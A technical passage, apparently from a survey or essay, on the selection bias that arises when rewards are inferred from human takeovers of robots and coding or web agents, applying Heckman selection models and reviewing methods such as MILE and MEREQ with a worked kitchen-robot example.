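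The learner uses the reports to rank stretches of driving. A stretch where the expert took over at tolerance 2 must have accumulated more error than one the expert left alone at a tolerance of 2 or less. If the expert's tolerance was 4, the lack of a takeover rules out very little. This is the censoring interpretation of a non-intervention, with a varying limit that the expert reports.

The only experiment that isolates the effect of delay used a simulated expert. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with the same algorithm, HG-DAgger, on datasets of equal size that differed in how late the expert took over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays, about a fifth lower than with short ones.

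Human experts supervised simulated cars, and all the algorithms learned from the same late takeovers, so the results measure the benefit of modelling delay. On a four-lane highway, the method that used reported tolerances crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Expert Intervention Learning failed in every run, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to late takeovers that led it to count bad driving as good. Replacing the reported tolerances with the target tolerances raised the new method's failure rate to 58%. At a simulated intersection its advantage was much smaller. It failed in 40% of runs, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger.

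### Operators and instructions

Different people supervising the same task produce different logs. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) had three operators use *I3L*, a system for correcting robots by hand, to supervise a robot arm as it learned to hang mugs. In the first round of 25 episodes, the operators were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Part of the difference may come from how long each operator kept control rather than how readily they took it. If the three logs were pooled, a learner could still wrongly infer worse behaviour by the robot from one operator's habits.

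The machine's behaviour also affects how often people take over. Across the study's eight tasks, takeovers per episode fell by 63% over four rounds of retraining, while the robots' average success rate without help rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. Growing trust may have contributed to the fall in takeovers, but it can't explain why the robots became more successful on their own.

Sometimes the takeover rule is partly a written instruction. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected training, so they gave their operators a protocol:

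1. Control the robot fully for the first three to five episodes.
2. After that, if the robot deviates severely, do not intervene, and let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it deviates severely twice in the same place, intervene earlier in the next episode.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task.

In the second step, a severe error, usually a reason to intervene, becomes a reason to leave the robot alone. This is sensible, since a robot that receives constant help may come to depend on it. But a learner that interpreted non-intervention as approval would count some of the robot's worst behaviour as approved. Zhao and colleagues admit that operators can't follow the protocol strictly, so the analyst knows only part of the rule for intervening. That is still more than most datasets provide, and the instructions are easy to publish.

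Operators also vary in skill. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who knew the equipment and when to intervene, with one who was prone to mistakes. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, while the other needed 125. Training that imitated their corrections gave much less consistent results than training that also learned from the robot's own successes and failures.

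### Beliefs about the machine

Two supervisors can judge identical behaviour differently because they expect different things to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

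People who saw the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who saw good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment measured preferences between clips, so it is only indirect evidence about takeovers. A similar effect seems likely, though, because people deciding whether to take over have to guess what the machine will do next. If a kitchen supervisor saw the robot drop a cup yesterday, they may step in today over a shortfall they would otherwise have tolerated. The extra takeovers would then partly reflect yesterday's performance.

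### Coding and web agents

Software agents produce far larger logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They therefore pushed back in nearly half of the turns they didn't interrupt.

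This is strong evidence against interpreting non-intervention as approval, because developers complained about work they had not interrupted. Some problems were probably visible only at the end, and some developers were probably doing something else, since the longest turns lasted almost an hour. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical, and language models labelled the complaints. But the gap between 4.5% and 45.7% is too wide for labelling errors alone to explain.

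These logs make it hard to tell whether developers kept the agent's code because they were satisfied with it or because they didn't check it closely. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better in the first group of sessions, or the developers may have checked it less.

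Experience also changes when people intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users can stop a bad step by refusing to approve it, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, interruptions rise with trust, and comparing interruption rates would make the agent look worse when used by the people who trust it most.

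Requiring people to approve every step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

A randomized test gives the cleanest evidence that the machine's behaviour itself affects how often people step in. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that automatically detects and corrects a coding agent's misbehaviour. In a live trial, engineers whose agents had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than the control group. Randomization should have balanced the two groups on trust, workload and temperament, so the difference probably comes from what the agents did. The effect is small, but the agents also improved only slightly, with their rate of failed tool calls falling from 5.29% to 5.07%.

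In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with a web agent that they could pause or override. Participants gave several reasons for stepping in. They corrected errors and broke the agent out of loops. They stated preferences that they had left out of the original request, sometimes because they noticed them only when the agent did something else. They also took over steps the agent handled badly, such as captchas, and stopped it before steps where a mistake might be impossible to undo.

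The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they handed control back. One group intervened late and usually finished the task themselves, and another made short, early corrections and returned control. A third alternated with the agent throughout. The fourth let the agent work alone. Its data contained no interventions, so Guo and colleagues left it out when training models to predict takeovers. A reward learned from takeovers would also leave these people out, even if they were unhappy with the results.

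Takeovers were hard to predict even for the remaining groups. The models received the current screen, the history of the task and the agent's proposed action. The best model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.30 for takeovers, while predicting a takeover at every step would have scored 0.26. The training set had only 1,247 steps and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so better predictions are probably possible. The progress rule for robots has a similar F1 score of 0.27. In both settings, the recorded features leave most of the variation in takeovers unexplained. The rest could be due to anything from random glances away to errors missing from the log.

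### Which causes follow the reward

A cause of takeovers biases the inferred reward to the extent that it is related to the shortfall and not recorded in the log. Some causes are part of the shortfall by definition, while others affect only whether the supervisor acts.

| Cause | Related to the shortfall? | What a log could record |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of recent errors | Yes | Recent history, and a score after each takeover |
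| Stakes, such as a laptop in the cup's path | Yes | Nearby objects, and whether damage would be reversible |
| A step the machine cannot perform | Yes, but it reveals inability more than preference | The type of step and the supervisor's stated reason |
| Personal tolerance | Only through how harshly the person scores | The supervisor's identity and reported tolerance |
| Trust | Often, through past performance | Ratings of trust, approval settings and earlier failures |
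| Attention | Often, through trust | Direction of gaze, or which window is open |
| Effort of taking over | Usually not | Distance to the controls and the type of control |
| Workload | Usually not | Other tasks, and the number of machines supervised |
| Instructions | Depends on the instructions | The written protocol |

None of the studies above varied effort or workload, so the table includes these two factors on the basis of common sense. Both are easy to record, and because they have no obvious link to the shortfall, they are natural candidates for an exclusion restriction. Workload could still violate that restriction. If one person supervises several kitchen robots and a slippery batch of cups makes all the robots fail at once, the supervisor is busiest when the shortfall is highest.

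Trust is harder to deal with because it depends on everything the supervisor has seen the robot do, including moments that nobody scored. Asking the supervisor to rate their trust before each session would help, as would recording whether they were looking at the robot. Severity is the one cause that can't be fully recorded when the supervisor doesn't intervene, because recording it would require the missing score.

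## How self-selection distorts the inferred reward

If supervisors take over partly because of problems the log doesn't record, the average score at takeovers is too high. A standard econometric result gives the size of the error for any takeover rate. The same result explains why comparisons between situations can also be wrong, which matters more for a robot that uses the inferred reward to choose between actions.

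### The size of the error

Split the shortfall at any moment into two parts:

shortfall = (part explained by recorded features) + U

U is an error term covering everything the log does not record. We assume that U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The supervisor's impression of how badly the robot is doing is the sum of the same explained part and a separate error, V. We assume that V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that U and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The supervisor takes over when the impression passes a limit, which means that V exceeds some threshold c.

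Under these assumptions U equals ρσV + W, where W has mean 0 and is independent of V. Takeovers depend only on V, so W still averages 0 among them, and the mean error at takeovers is

E[U | V > c] = ρσ × E[V | V > c]

The last term is the average of a standard normal variable over the part of its range above c. To find it, integrate v × φ(v) from c upward, where φ is the normal density, and divide by the probability of exceeding c. The derivative of φ(v) is −v × φ(v), so the integral is simply φ(c). The result is the inverse Mills ratio:

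λ(c) = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

where 1 − Φ(c) is the probability that V exceeds c, or the takeover rate. The mean error at takeovers is therefore ρσλ(c).

In the kitchen example, the explained part is 4.0 at every moment, σ is 1 and ρ is 0.8. The supervisor takes over when the impression exceeds 5, so c is 1. A standard normal variable exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and λ(1) is 1.525. The mean error is 0.8 × 1.525 = 1.22, so the scores average 5.22 when the true value is 4.0.

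Changing only the supervisor's limit gives the following results for the same robot:

| Takeover rate | Inverse Mills ratio | Average score at takeovers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.64 | 0.64 |
| 16% | 1.53 | 5.22 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 5.65 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 6.13 | 2.13 |

Engineers hope takeovers will become rare, but the error in the inferred reward grows as this happens, because the supervisor then steps in only at more extreme moments.

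If ρ is 0, there is no error at any takeover rate. If ρ is negative, the takeover scores are too low. This could happen under the protocol of Zhao and colleagues, who told operators to leave the robot alone after a severe deviation. The exact figures depend on the normal curve, but the takeover scores will be too high whenever the shortfall tends to rise with the supervisor's impression.

### False differences between situations

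The error in a score depends on the takeover rate, which usually varies between situations. If every score were instead too high by the same 1.22, the error would cancel whenever the robot compared two actions, and the robot could still choose well.

Suppose the kitchen robot carries glass and plastic cups equally badly, with a true average shortfall of 4.0 for both. The supervisor worries about broken glass, so takes over a glass cup when the impression exceeds 4 and a plastic one only when it exceeds 5. The supervisor then takes over 50% of the time with glass and 16% of the time with plastic. Takeover scores average 4.64 for glass and 5.22 for plastic. This false difference of 0.58 makes the robot look worse with plastic.

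A difference of this size can reverse a true ranking. If the shortfall with glass were really 4.3, and the supervisor still took control half the time, the glass scores would average 4.94. Plastic would still look worse at 5.22, so a robot that could choose its cups would pick glass, even though it handles glass less well.

A learner that counts takeovers would make the opposite mistake. The method by Luo and colleagues, which gives a reward of −1 for each takeover, would penalize glass about three times as heavily as plastic. So two reasonable methods could give opposite answers from the same log about which cup the robot handles worse, even though it handles both equally well.

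Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection bias as a missing-variable problem. A regression on selected cases leaves out the term ρσλ(c), and any recorded feature that changes the takeover rate picks up part of that term's effect. Economists met this problem in studies of women's wages, where a regression on employed women can show a link between children and wages even if having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not the wage she could earn. For the kitchen robot, the cup's material plays the same role as having children.

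### What complete data would leave open

Most reward learners work from behaviour instead of scores, so they also face ambiguity that even perfect data can't remove. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards lead to the same noisily rational behaviour exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change. The same result appears in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

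One of these changes is potential shaping. It assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on future rewards. If Φ is 3 beside the table and 0 everywhere else, the robot gains about 3 points on arriving at the table and loses 3 on leaving. This alters many individual rewards without changing what a noisily rational person would do. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

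Neither potential shaping nor moving reward between outcomes affects the shortfall, which is the value of the supervisor's action minus the value of the robot's. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so Φ(s) cancels in the subtraction. Moving reward between outcomes doesn't change action values. The error of 1.22 therefore can't come from this ambiguity in the reward.

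Selection does worsen another kind of ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate "representational" unidentifiability, such as the units of the reward, which no amount of observation can settle, from "experimental" unidentifiability, which arises when one environment is too limited to distinguish between two genuinely different rewards. Watching the same agent in other environments can remove the experimental kind, but a supervisor who takes over only near the laptop gives the learner a very limited set of situations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that changing the reward for states and actions the expert never reaches does not affect the expert's behaviour. If the learner uses only human-controlled steps, the open floor is effectively a region the expert never reaches.

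This kind of ambiguity leaves several rewards that fit the data equally well, but selection bias can make a wrong reward fit better than the right one.

### Comparing takeovers with whole episodes

MEREQ, the method by Chen and colleagues, illustrates how this can happen when a learner infers reward from behaviour. It starts with a robot that already has a working policy, and assumes that the human's reward is the robot's original reward plus a residual:

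human's reward = original reward + θ × f

where f is a list of features and θ is a list of weights. In a highway simulation, the original reward had weights of −0.5 for collisions and 0.4 for high speed, and the simulated expert also had a weight of 0.5 for staying in the right-hand lane. The learner has to infer only this extra preference. It doesn't need to know the original reward, because the original policy carries the necessary information about it.

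The learner adjusts the weights by following a gradient:

gradient = (features on the human's segments) − (features expected on segments of the same length under the current weights)

If the human spends more time in the right-hand lane than the current weights predict, the weight for that lane goes up.

Calculating the expected features exactly would mean averaging over every possible segment. Chen and colleagues instead let the current policy drive in simulation and use an approximation:

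expected features ≈ (number of human-controlled steps) × (average features per step over whole episodes)

The simulated segments must have the same length as the human's, but the paper doesn't mention starting them in the same states. The usage guide for the public code lists no option for this either. If the implementation follows the approximation as written, it compares the human's behavior in trouble spots with the robot's average behavior everywhere.

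In an invented episode of 100 steps, the kitchen robot spends 90 steps on open floor and 10 passing the laptop. The feature is closeness to electronics, which is 0 on the open floor and would be 1.0 if the robot carried the cup straight over the laptop. The supervisor takes over for those 10 steps and steers round the laptop, at a closeness of 0.6.

The robot's average closeness to electronics is 0.1 over a whole episode of its own driving. The approximation compares the human's 0.6 with this 0.1, a difference of +0.5 per step, so the learner infers that the supervisor likes to be near electronics. If the simulated segments had started where the takeover began, the comparison would have been 0.6 against 1.0, a difference of −0.4, and the learner would have correctly inferred that the supervisor wants more distance.

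The bottle-pushing simulation that Chen and colleagues used has a similar risk. The simulated expert wanted the robot to push a wine bottle near its base, and took over when the tip of the robot's tool stayed too high above the table. The expert's segments therefore started with a high tool tip, and the learner had to infer the weight of tip height from them. Once the robot had learned to keep its tool low most of the time, the few remaining takeovers could have made the expert appear to prefer a higher position.

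The full method probably avoids much of this error. It adds the robot's undisturbed steps, apart from those just before a takeover, to the human's data as "good-enough" behaviour. In the kitchen episode, if all 90 steps on the open floor counted as good enough, the combined data would have a total closeness of 90 × 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6. A whole episode of the robot's own driving has a total of 10. The difference is −4, or −0.4 for each human-controlled step, as in the matched comparison. However, the learner has to treat non-intervention as approval, with all the problems that brings.

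The experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the bottle-pushing simulation, where the true reward was known, the expert's average reward was −115.9, compared with −140.5 for the full method and −184.7 for the version without good-enough steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of these steps to lower variance, since a few takeovers give a noisy gradient. Better-matched situations may also have contributed, but the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The full method also beat every alternative in this test, including HG-DAgger at −157.5, so any remaining mismatch didn't prevent it from learning a useful policy.

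### Uneven coverage and unrecorded causes

Takeovers come disproportionately from difficult situations. Reweighting corrects for this if the scores are missing at random.

In a variant of the kitchen example, suppose the robot spends 20% of its time near electronics, where the average shortfall is 6, and the rest elsewhere, where the average is 3.5. The overall mean is again 4.0. The supervisor takes over at a random 48% of moments near electronics and a random 8% elsewhere, or 16% overall. The raw average of the takeover scores is 5.0. Weighting each score by 1 divided by the takeover rate in its area gives an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.0.

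Robot training often weights the data in the opposite direction. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report by a prizewinner in a robot garment-folding competition, describes giving the highest weight to human corrections and collecting them mainly from the hardest starting positions. The garments in the final round were mostly easier than expected. The author suspects that practising clean folds from easy positions would have earned a higher score.

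A controlled experiment found that uneven coverage can greatly worsen a policy's performance. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to imitate human recoveries from its own failures in simulated household tasks, and compared it with a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Imitating the recoveries raised the success rate from held-out failures by 29.4 percentage points on the three easier difficulty levels. But the success rate from ordinary starting positions, across all five levels, fell by 30.0 points relative to the original policy.

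Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training data reduced this loss to 16.5 points but made the robot worse at recovering. The improvement depended heavily on the time limit. Under a stricter limit that the researchers had set in advance, the loss was 33.2 points without the demonstrations and 30.9 with them. These results concern imitation rather than reward inference, but a reward learned only from the same recoveries would be based on equally little information about ordinary driving.

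If the scores are missing not at random, reweighting can make the estimate worse. In the glass and plastic example, suppose half of all moments involve glass. About three quarters of the takeovers then involve glass, and the raw average of all the scores is 4.78. Weighting the two materials equally, to match their true shares, raises the average to 4.93, which is further from 4.0. The average rises because the extra weight goes to plastic, where takeovers are rarer and their scores more extreme.

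The two examples look alike in a log, although takeovers were random within each area in one example and still depended on the shortfall within each material in the other. Correcting the cup scores requires a model of the supervisor's choice or some other assumption about the missing scores.

### What the robot would have done next

A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done next. When the supervisor grabs the joystick as the robot nears the laptop, nobody finds out whether the robot would have turned in time. An action's value includes its future consequences, so the supervisor's score at that moment is partly a prediction of those consequences.

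Suppose the supervisor expects the robot to carry the cup over the laptop and gives a shortfall of 9. If the robot would have swerved in half of such cases, and the true shortfall in those cases is 3, the average should be 6. Correcting for missing scores would not remove this error, because it is in the recorded scores. The error probably also varies with how much the supervisor trusts the robot.

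The human's actions after a takeover don't show what the robot would have done. *ValueFormer* (2026), a system that learns to detect robot failures partly from takeovers, gives human-controlled steps half weight when learning how well the robot is doing, because they reflect the human's actions rather than the policy's. It also assumes that the trouble started 1.5 seconds before the takeover, and it excludes the 3.5 seconds before that from its yes-or-no failure signal as ambiguous. These adjustments help locate the mistake, but they don't show what would have happened if the human hadn't intervened.

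A takeover also changes what the robot encounters afterwards. Once the supervisor has steered the cup past the laptop, the robot resumes from a position it might never have reached alone. *Physical AI* therefore recommends counting a task completed after a takeover as assisted, even if the robot handled the final part. The kitchen robot's mean shortfall of 4.0 likewise covers only the moments it meets under supervision. Without a supervisor, it would also have to continue after its own spills, and its mean shortfall could be higher.

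In simulation, researchers can observe what the policy would have done if the human had not taken over. Li and colleagues saved the exact simulator state during each failure, so they could restart any policy from the same moment, including the original one. They also kept the operator from choosing when to intervene. An annotator marked an interval in which each failure began, and the operator took control at ten randomly selected moments within it.

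Random timing removes the operator's judgement about when to step in, but the episodes are still selected. The researchers started from runs that had failed to finish in time and screened out near misses, so their takeovers come only from failures. The method is also hard to apply outside simulation, because nobody can restore a real kitchen to the exact state it was in before a cup fell.

### Supervisors with different limits

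Combining logs from several people also introduces bias. Suppose two supervisors watch the same kitchen robot for equal lengths of time, and the strict one takes over at 50% of moments while the lenient one takes over at 5%. Their scores average 4.64 and 5.65 respectively, so an analyst might conclude that the robot behaves about one point worse for the lenient supervisor. The strict supervisor also supplies ten of every eleven takeovers, so the combined reward would mostly reflect their preferences.

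A formula that is correct for a single supervisor can fail on pooled data. The two supervisors' combined scores average 4.73, and their overall takeover rate is 27.5%. For a single supervisor with that rate, the inverse Mills ratio is 1.21 and the error is 0.97. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 3.76, which is too low. Applying the formula to each supervisor separately gives the correct value of 4.0 for both, so logs should at least identify who was supervising.

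Supervisors also differ in how consistently they choose. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* through β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model. They prove that the likelihood of a poor choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever the assumed β. Overestimating β is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, and a shared value that suits a careful supervisor will be too high for a careless one.

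Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known reward and asking for feedback based on it. In their experiments, five questions on each of four such rewards were enough to produce better inferences than a default β. Estimating β for each supervisor would help with pooled logs but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because β measures consistency, and equally consistent supervisors can differ greatly in what they tolerate.

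### Bias over several rounds of training

Engineers usually retrain the robot and then collect more takeovers. Each round changes the robot's behaviour and may also change how closely the supervisor watches. The table applies the bias formula to a second round of the kitchen example. A supervisor who relaxes raises the limit from 5 to 5.5.

| Situation | True mean shortfall | Takeover rate | Average score at takeovers |
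|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4.0 | 16% | 5.22 |
| Robot improves, same limit | 3.0 | 2.3% | 4.90 |
| Robot improves, supervisor relaxes | 3.0 | 0.6% | 5.26 |
| Robot unchanged, supervisor relaxes | 4.0 | 6.7% | 5.55 |

If the supervisor keeps the same limit, the robot improves by one point but the takeover scores improve by only 0.32, because the remaining takeovers come from rarer and more extreme moments. If the supervisor also relaxes, the scores get slightly worse. An engineer who looked only at the scores would think the retraining had failed, and one who looked only at the takeover rate would see a large improvement even when the robot hadn't changed.

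These errors can compound if they affect what the robot learns next. In the example of the glass and plastic cups, plastic wrongly appeared worse by 0.58. Suppose the engineers respond by concentrating on plastic, and the true shortfall falls to 3.5 with plastic but rises to 4.5 with glass. With the same limits as before, takeover scores in the second round average 5.05 for plastic and 4.91 for glass. Plastic still looks worse, although the robot is now a point worse with glass, so the engineers keep concentrating on plastic when glass needs more work.

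If this continued with fixed limits, the mistake would eventually show up in the scores, but only once glass was about 1.3 points worse. A change in vigilance can delay the correction. If the supervisor notices the poor handling of glass and lowers that limit from 4 to 3.5, this extra care reduces the average score for glass to 4.73 and increases its false advantage from 0.14 to 0.32.

Keeping old data can add to the problem. In their comparisons, Chen and colleagues calculated the gradient using the expert's segments from every round, but took the expected features from the current policy. The old takeovers come from situations that an earlier version of the robot got into, and the current version may rarely encounter them. The mismatch between trouble spots and average driving could therefore grow as the robot improves. Without the old data, however, the gradient would be very noisy in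 later rounds, which contain few takeovers.

Some algorithms also depend directly on the takeover rate. The method by Teegavarapu and colleagues gives human-controlled steps a bonus whose influence fades as takeovers become less frequent, so it would also fade if the supervisor just stopped paying attention. Chen and colleagues stop training once the human controls less than a set share of the steps, with thresholds between 5% and 15% in their tests. They could check the result in simulation because they knew the expert's reward, but that check isn't available with a human supervisor. A supervisor who relaxes could therefore end the training of a robot that has not improved.

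## Heckman-style selection models for takeovers

The average score at takeovers is too high by ρσλ(c). The takeover rate determines λ(c), the inverse Mills ratio, but ρσ depends on how closely the supervisor's impression tracks problems missing from the log. Heckman's 1979 article gives a way to estimate ρσ from the selected data and remove the error.

### The two-step estimator

The model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it:

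shortfall = xβ + U

takeover if zγ + V > 0

Here x is a list of logged features that affect the shortfall, z is a list of those that affect takeovers, and β and γ are their weights. As before, U and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The threshold c is now −zγ, so it can vary from moment to moment. The analyst takes four steps, which econometricians group into two stages of estimation:

1. Fit a probit model to every moment, with or without a takeover. A probit model sets the chance of a takeover to Φ(zγ), and fitting it gives an estimate of γ.
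2. Use that estimate to compute the inverse Mills ratio, φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ), for each takeover.
3. Regress the takeover scores on x and this ratio. The coefficient on the ratio estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β is free of selection bias if the assumptions hold.
4. Correct the standard errors.

The kitchen robot carries glass and plastic cups equally badly, but the supervisor's takeover rate is 50% with glass and 16% with plastic. The corresponding inverse Mills ratios are 0.80 and 1.53, and the average scores are 4.64 and 5.22. Dividing the 0.58 difference in scores by the 0.73 difference in ratios gives a ρσ of about 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.80 from 4.64 leaves 4.0, the true shortfall. This works only because the material affects takeovers and not the shortfall. If the takeover rate were the same everywhere, the ratio would be constant, and the regression couldn't separate its effect from the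 average shortfall.

The standard errors need correcting for two reasons. One is that the ratio is itself an estimate. The other is that selection narrows the spread of the scores by different amounts at different takeover rates. The variance of the error at takeovers is

σ² × [(1 − ρ²) + ρ²(1 + cλ − λ²)]

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.77 for glass and 0.70 for plastic, although the true value is 1 for both. Ordinary regression formulas assume a constant spread. Heckman derives a formula that allows for both problems and shows that the ordinary formula is correct if there is no selection bias, so an analyst can test for selection bias with an ordinary significance test on the ratio's coefficient.

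Fitting the probit model requires data on the non-interventions, even though they have no scores. A dataset of only corrections doesn't show how often the supervisor left the robot alone, so the method fails unless the takeover probabilities are known from another source. *Physical AI* recommends that logs keep the autonomous segments alongside the takeovers, with the trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. Apart from the scores, such logs would contain most of the data required to fit the two equations.

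A 1977 draft of Heckman's article applies the method to 1,735 married women, of whom 812 had worked in the previous year. It found clear evidence of selection bias in the hours they worked and little in their wages. The draft also shows that the probit model can be fragile: each year of past work experience had a weight of 0.098 when the model treated experience as an outside cause of working, but 0.046 when it allowed for unmeasured traits that affect both past and present work. A supervisor's number of earlier takeovers would cause the same problem. It predicts the next takeover well, but partly because both reflect the supervisor's unlogged fussiness.

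### Fitting both equations at once

The alternative is to estimate everything together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the whole log is most probable. For a takeover with score y, write u for (y − xβ) / σ. The two kinds of moment then contribute

takeover with score y: [φ(u) / σ] × Φ((zγ + ρu) / √(1 − ρ²))

non-intervention: 1 − Φ(zγ)

The last factor in the takeover line is the takeover rule, written in terms of the shortfall. With the running example's values, the supervisor takes over at 5% of moments when the shortfall is 4, 37% when it is 5 and 84% when it is 6.

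Maximum likelihood makes fuller use of the data because it also fits the shape of the score distribution, but this makes it rely more heavily on the assumption of normality. The two-step method needs V to be normal and the average of U to change linearly with V, but U itself need not be normal. The likelihood can also have several peaks, so Heckman suggests starting the search from the two-step estimates. The statistics package Stata offers both methods.

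### Supervisors who weigh gain against effort

Heckman's equations don't model why the supervisor takes over. An older model by the economist A. D. Roy includes a reason for the choice. *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Roy's model with a village where everyone either hunts or fishes, depending on which pays them more. The average income of the fishers will usually overestimate what a typical villager could earn by fishing, because people who would fish poorly tend to hunt instead.

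A kitchen supervisor who compares the gain from taking over with the effort it requires is making the same kind of choice. The gain is the shortfall, so the supervisor takes over when the shortfall exceeds the effort. If the effort never varied, this would be the strict censoring rule, with ρ equal to 1. If it varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of τ, and has no link to the shortfall, then

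ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

The running example fits this description exactly if the effort averages 5.25 points of shortfall and τ is 0.75. These values give a takeover rate of 16% and a correlation of 0.8. "Effort" here has to include every reason for holding back, such as reluctance to interrupt or hope that the robot will recover, so 5.25 points can be reasonable even though it would seem high for just picking up a joystick.

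Cherapanamjeri and colleagues list imitation learning as an application, with the example of a doctor who picks the best treatment for each patient using some information the learner never sees. Their algorithm recovers a linear model of each option's payoff from a polynomial amount of data in polynomial time. *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (2025), a follow-up, credits them with the first efficient algorithms for this problem, even for simple rules such as picking the largest payoff.

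Their guarantee doesn't carry over to takeovers. It assumes that the analyst knows the selection rule and sees the payoff of whichever option the person chose, but the kitchen log has no score when the supervisor leaves the robot alone. It also assumes that the errors in the different payoffs are unrelated, but a wet, slippery cup would lower the payoff whether the robot or the human handled it.

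### MILE

The nearest existing method for takeovers is MILE, in which Korkmaz and Bıyık model a supervisor who weighs gain against effort. The supervisor has an action a in mind, drawn from a noisily rational policy π(a | s), and has to decide before seeing what the robot does. The chance of a takeover is

P(takeover | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − R(s) − c)

where R(s) is the average value of what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Here c is the effort of taking over rather than Heckman's threshold. Averaging over the actions the supervisor might have in mind gives the overall chance of a takeover in that state.

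Under the Boltzmann model, differences in action value equal differences in the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. MILE can therefore replace Q with ln π and train a policy directly. It trains two neural networks, one for the human's policy and one for the human's expectation of the robot, by minimizing the average of two losses when actions are continuous:

- The intervention loss measures how well the model predicts whether a takeover happened at each timestep.
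- The policy loss measures how improbable the human's actions at takeovers are under the learned policy.

The intervention loss lets non-interventions influence the policy, which ordinary imitation of corrections doesn't allow.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on a lunar-lander game and three robot-arm tasks, starting from a weak policy. After one round of training on at most 15 episodes, MILE had the best or tied for the best result on all four. In a longer test on two of the tasks, with one new episode per round, MILE matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. These simulations can't show whether the takeover model is realistic, because the simulated supervisors followed that model.

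With a real robot arm and a human supervisor, MILE reached an 80% success rate at fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole after four rounds of three episodes each. In a separate study, ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same task. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so a rule that always predicted no takeover would have been right about 60–70% of the time. MILE's model predicted takeovers better than that rule and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. The participants had watched three of the robot's runs beforehand, which probably helped, since the method assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

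MILE has no equivalent of Heckman's ρ, which represents anything missing from the log that affects both the takeover and the outcome, such as a cup starting to slip. The randomness in MILE's takeover rule is unrelated to everything else, and takeovers and corrections are linked only by the value of the action the human has in mind.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also set the effort c by hand, whereas Heckman's probit model estimates the corresponding constant. In the simulations, they tuned c to keep takeovers below 30%. They also adjusted the noise in the takeover rule, because log-probabilities vary in scale between tasks. For the real robot they set c to 70 and the noise's standard deviation to 100, and for the lunar lander they used 3 and 1. A supervisor who expected to gain nothing would still take over 24% of the time under the robot settings, compared with 0.1% under the lander settings. These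 choices may suit policy training, but an analyst who wants to learn what the supervisor values would need to justify them.

Finally, MILE outputs a policy. Someone could convert the policy's log-probabilities back into differences in action value, but any error in the policy would become an error in the inferred reward.

### Selection among the human's own actions

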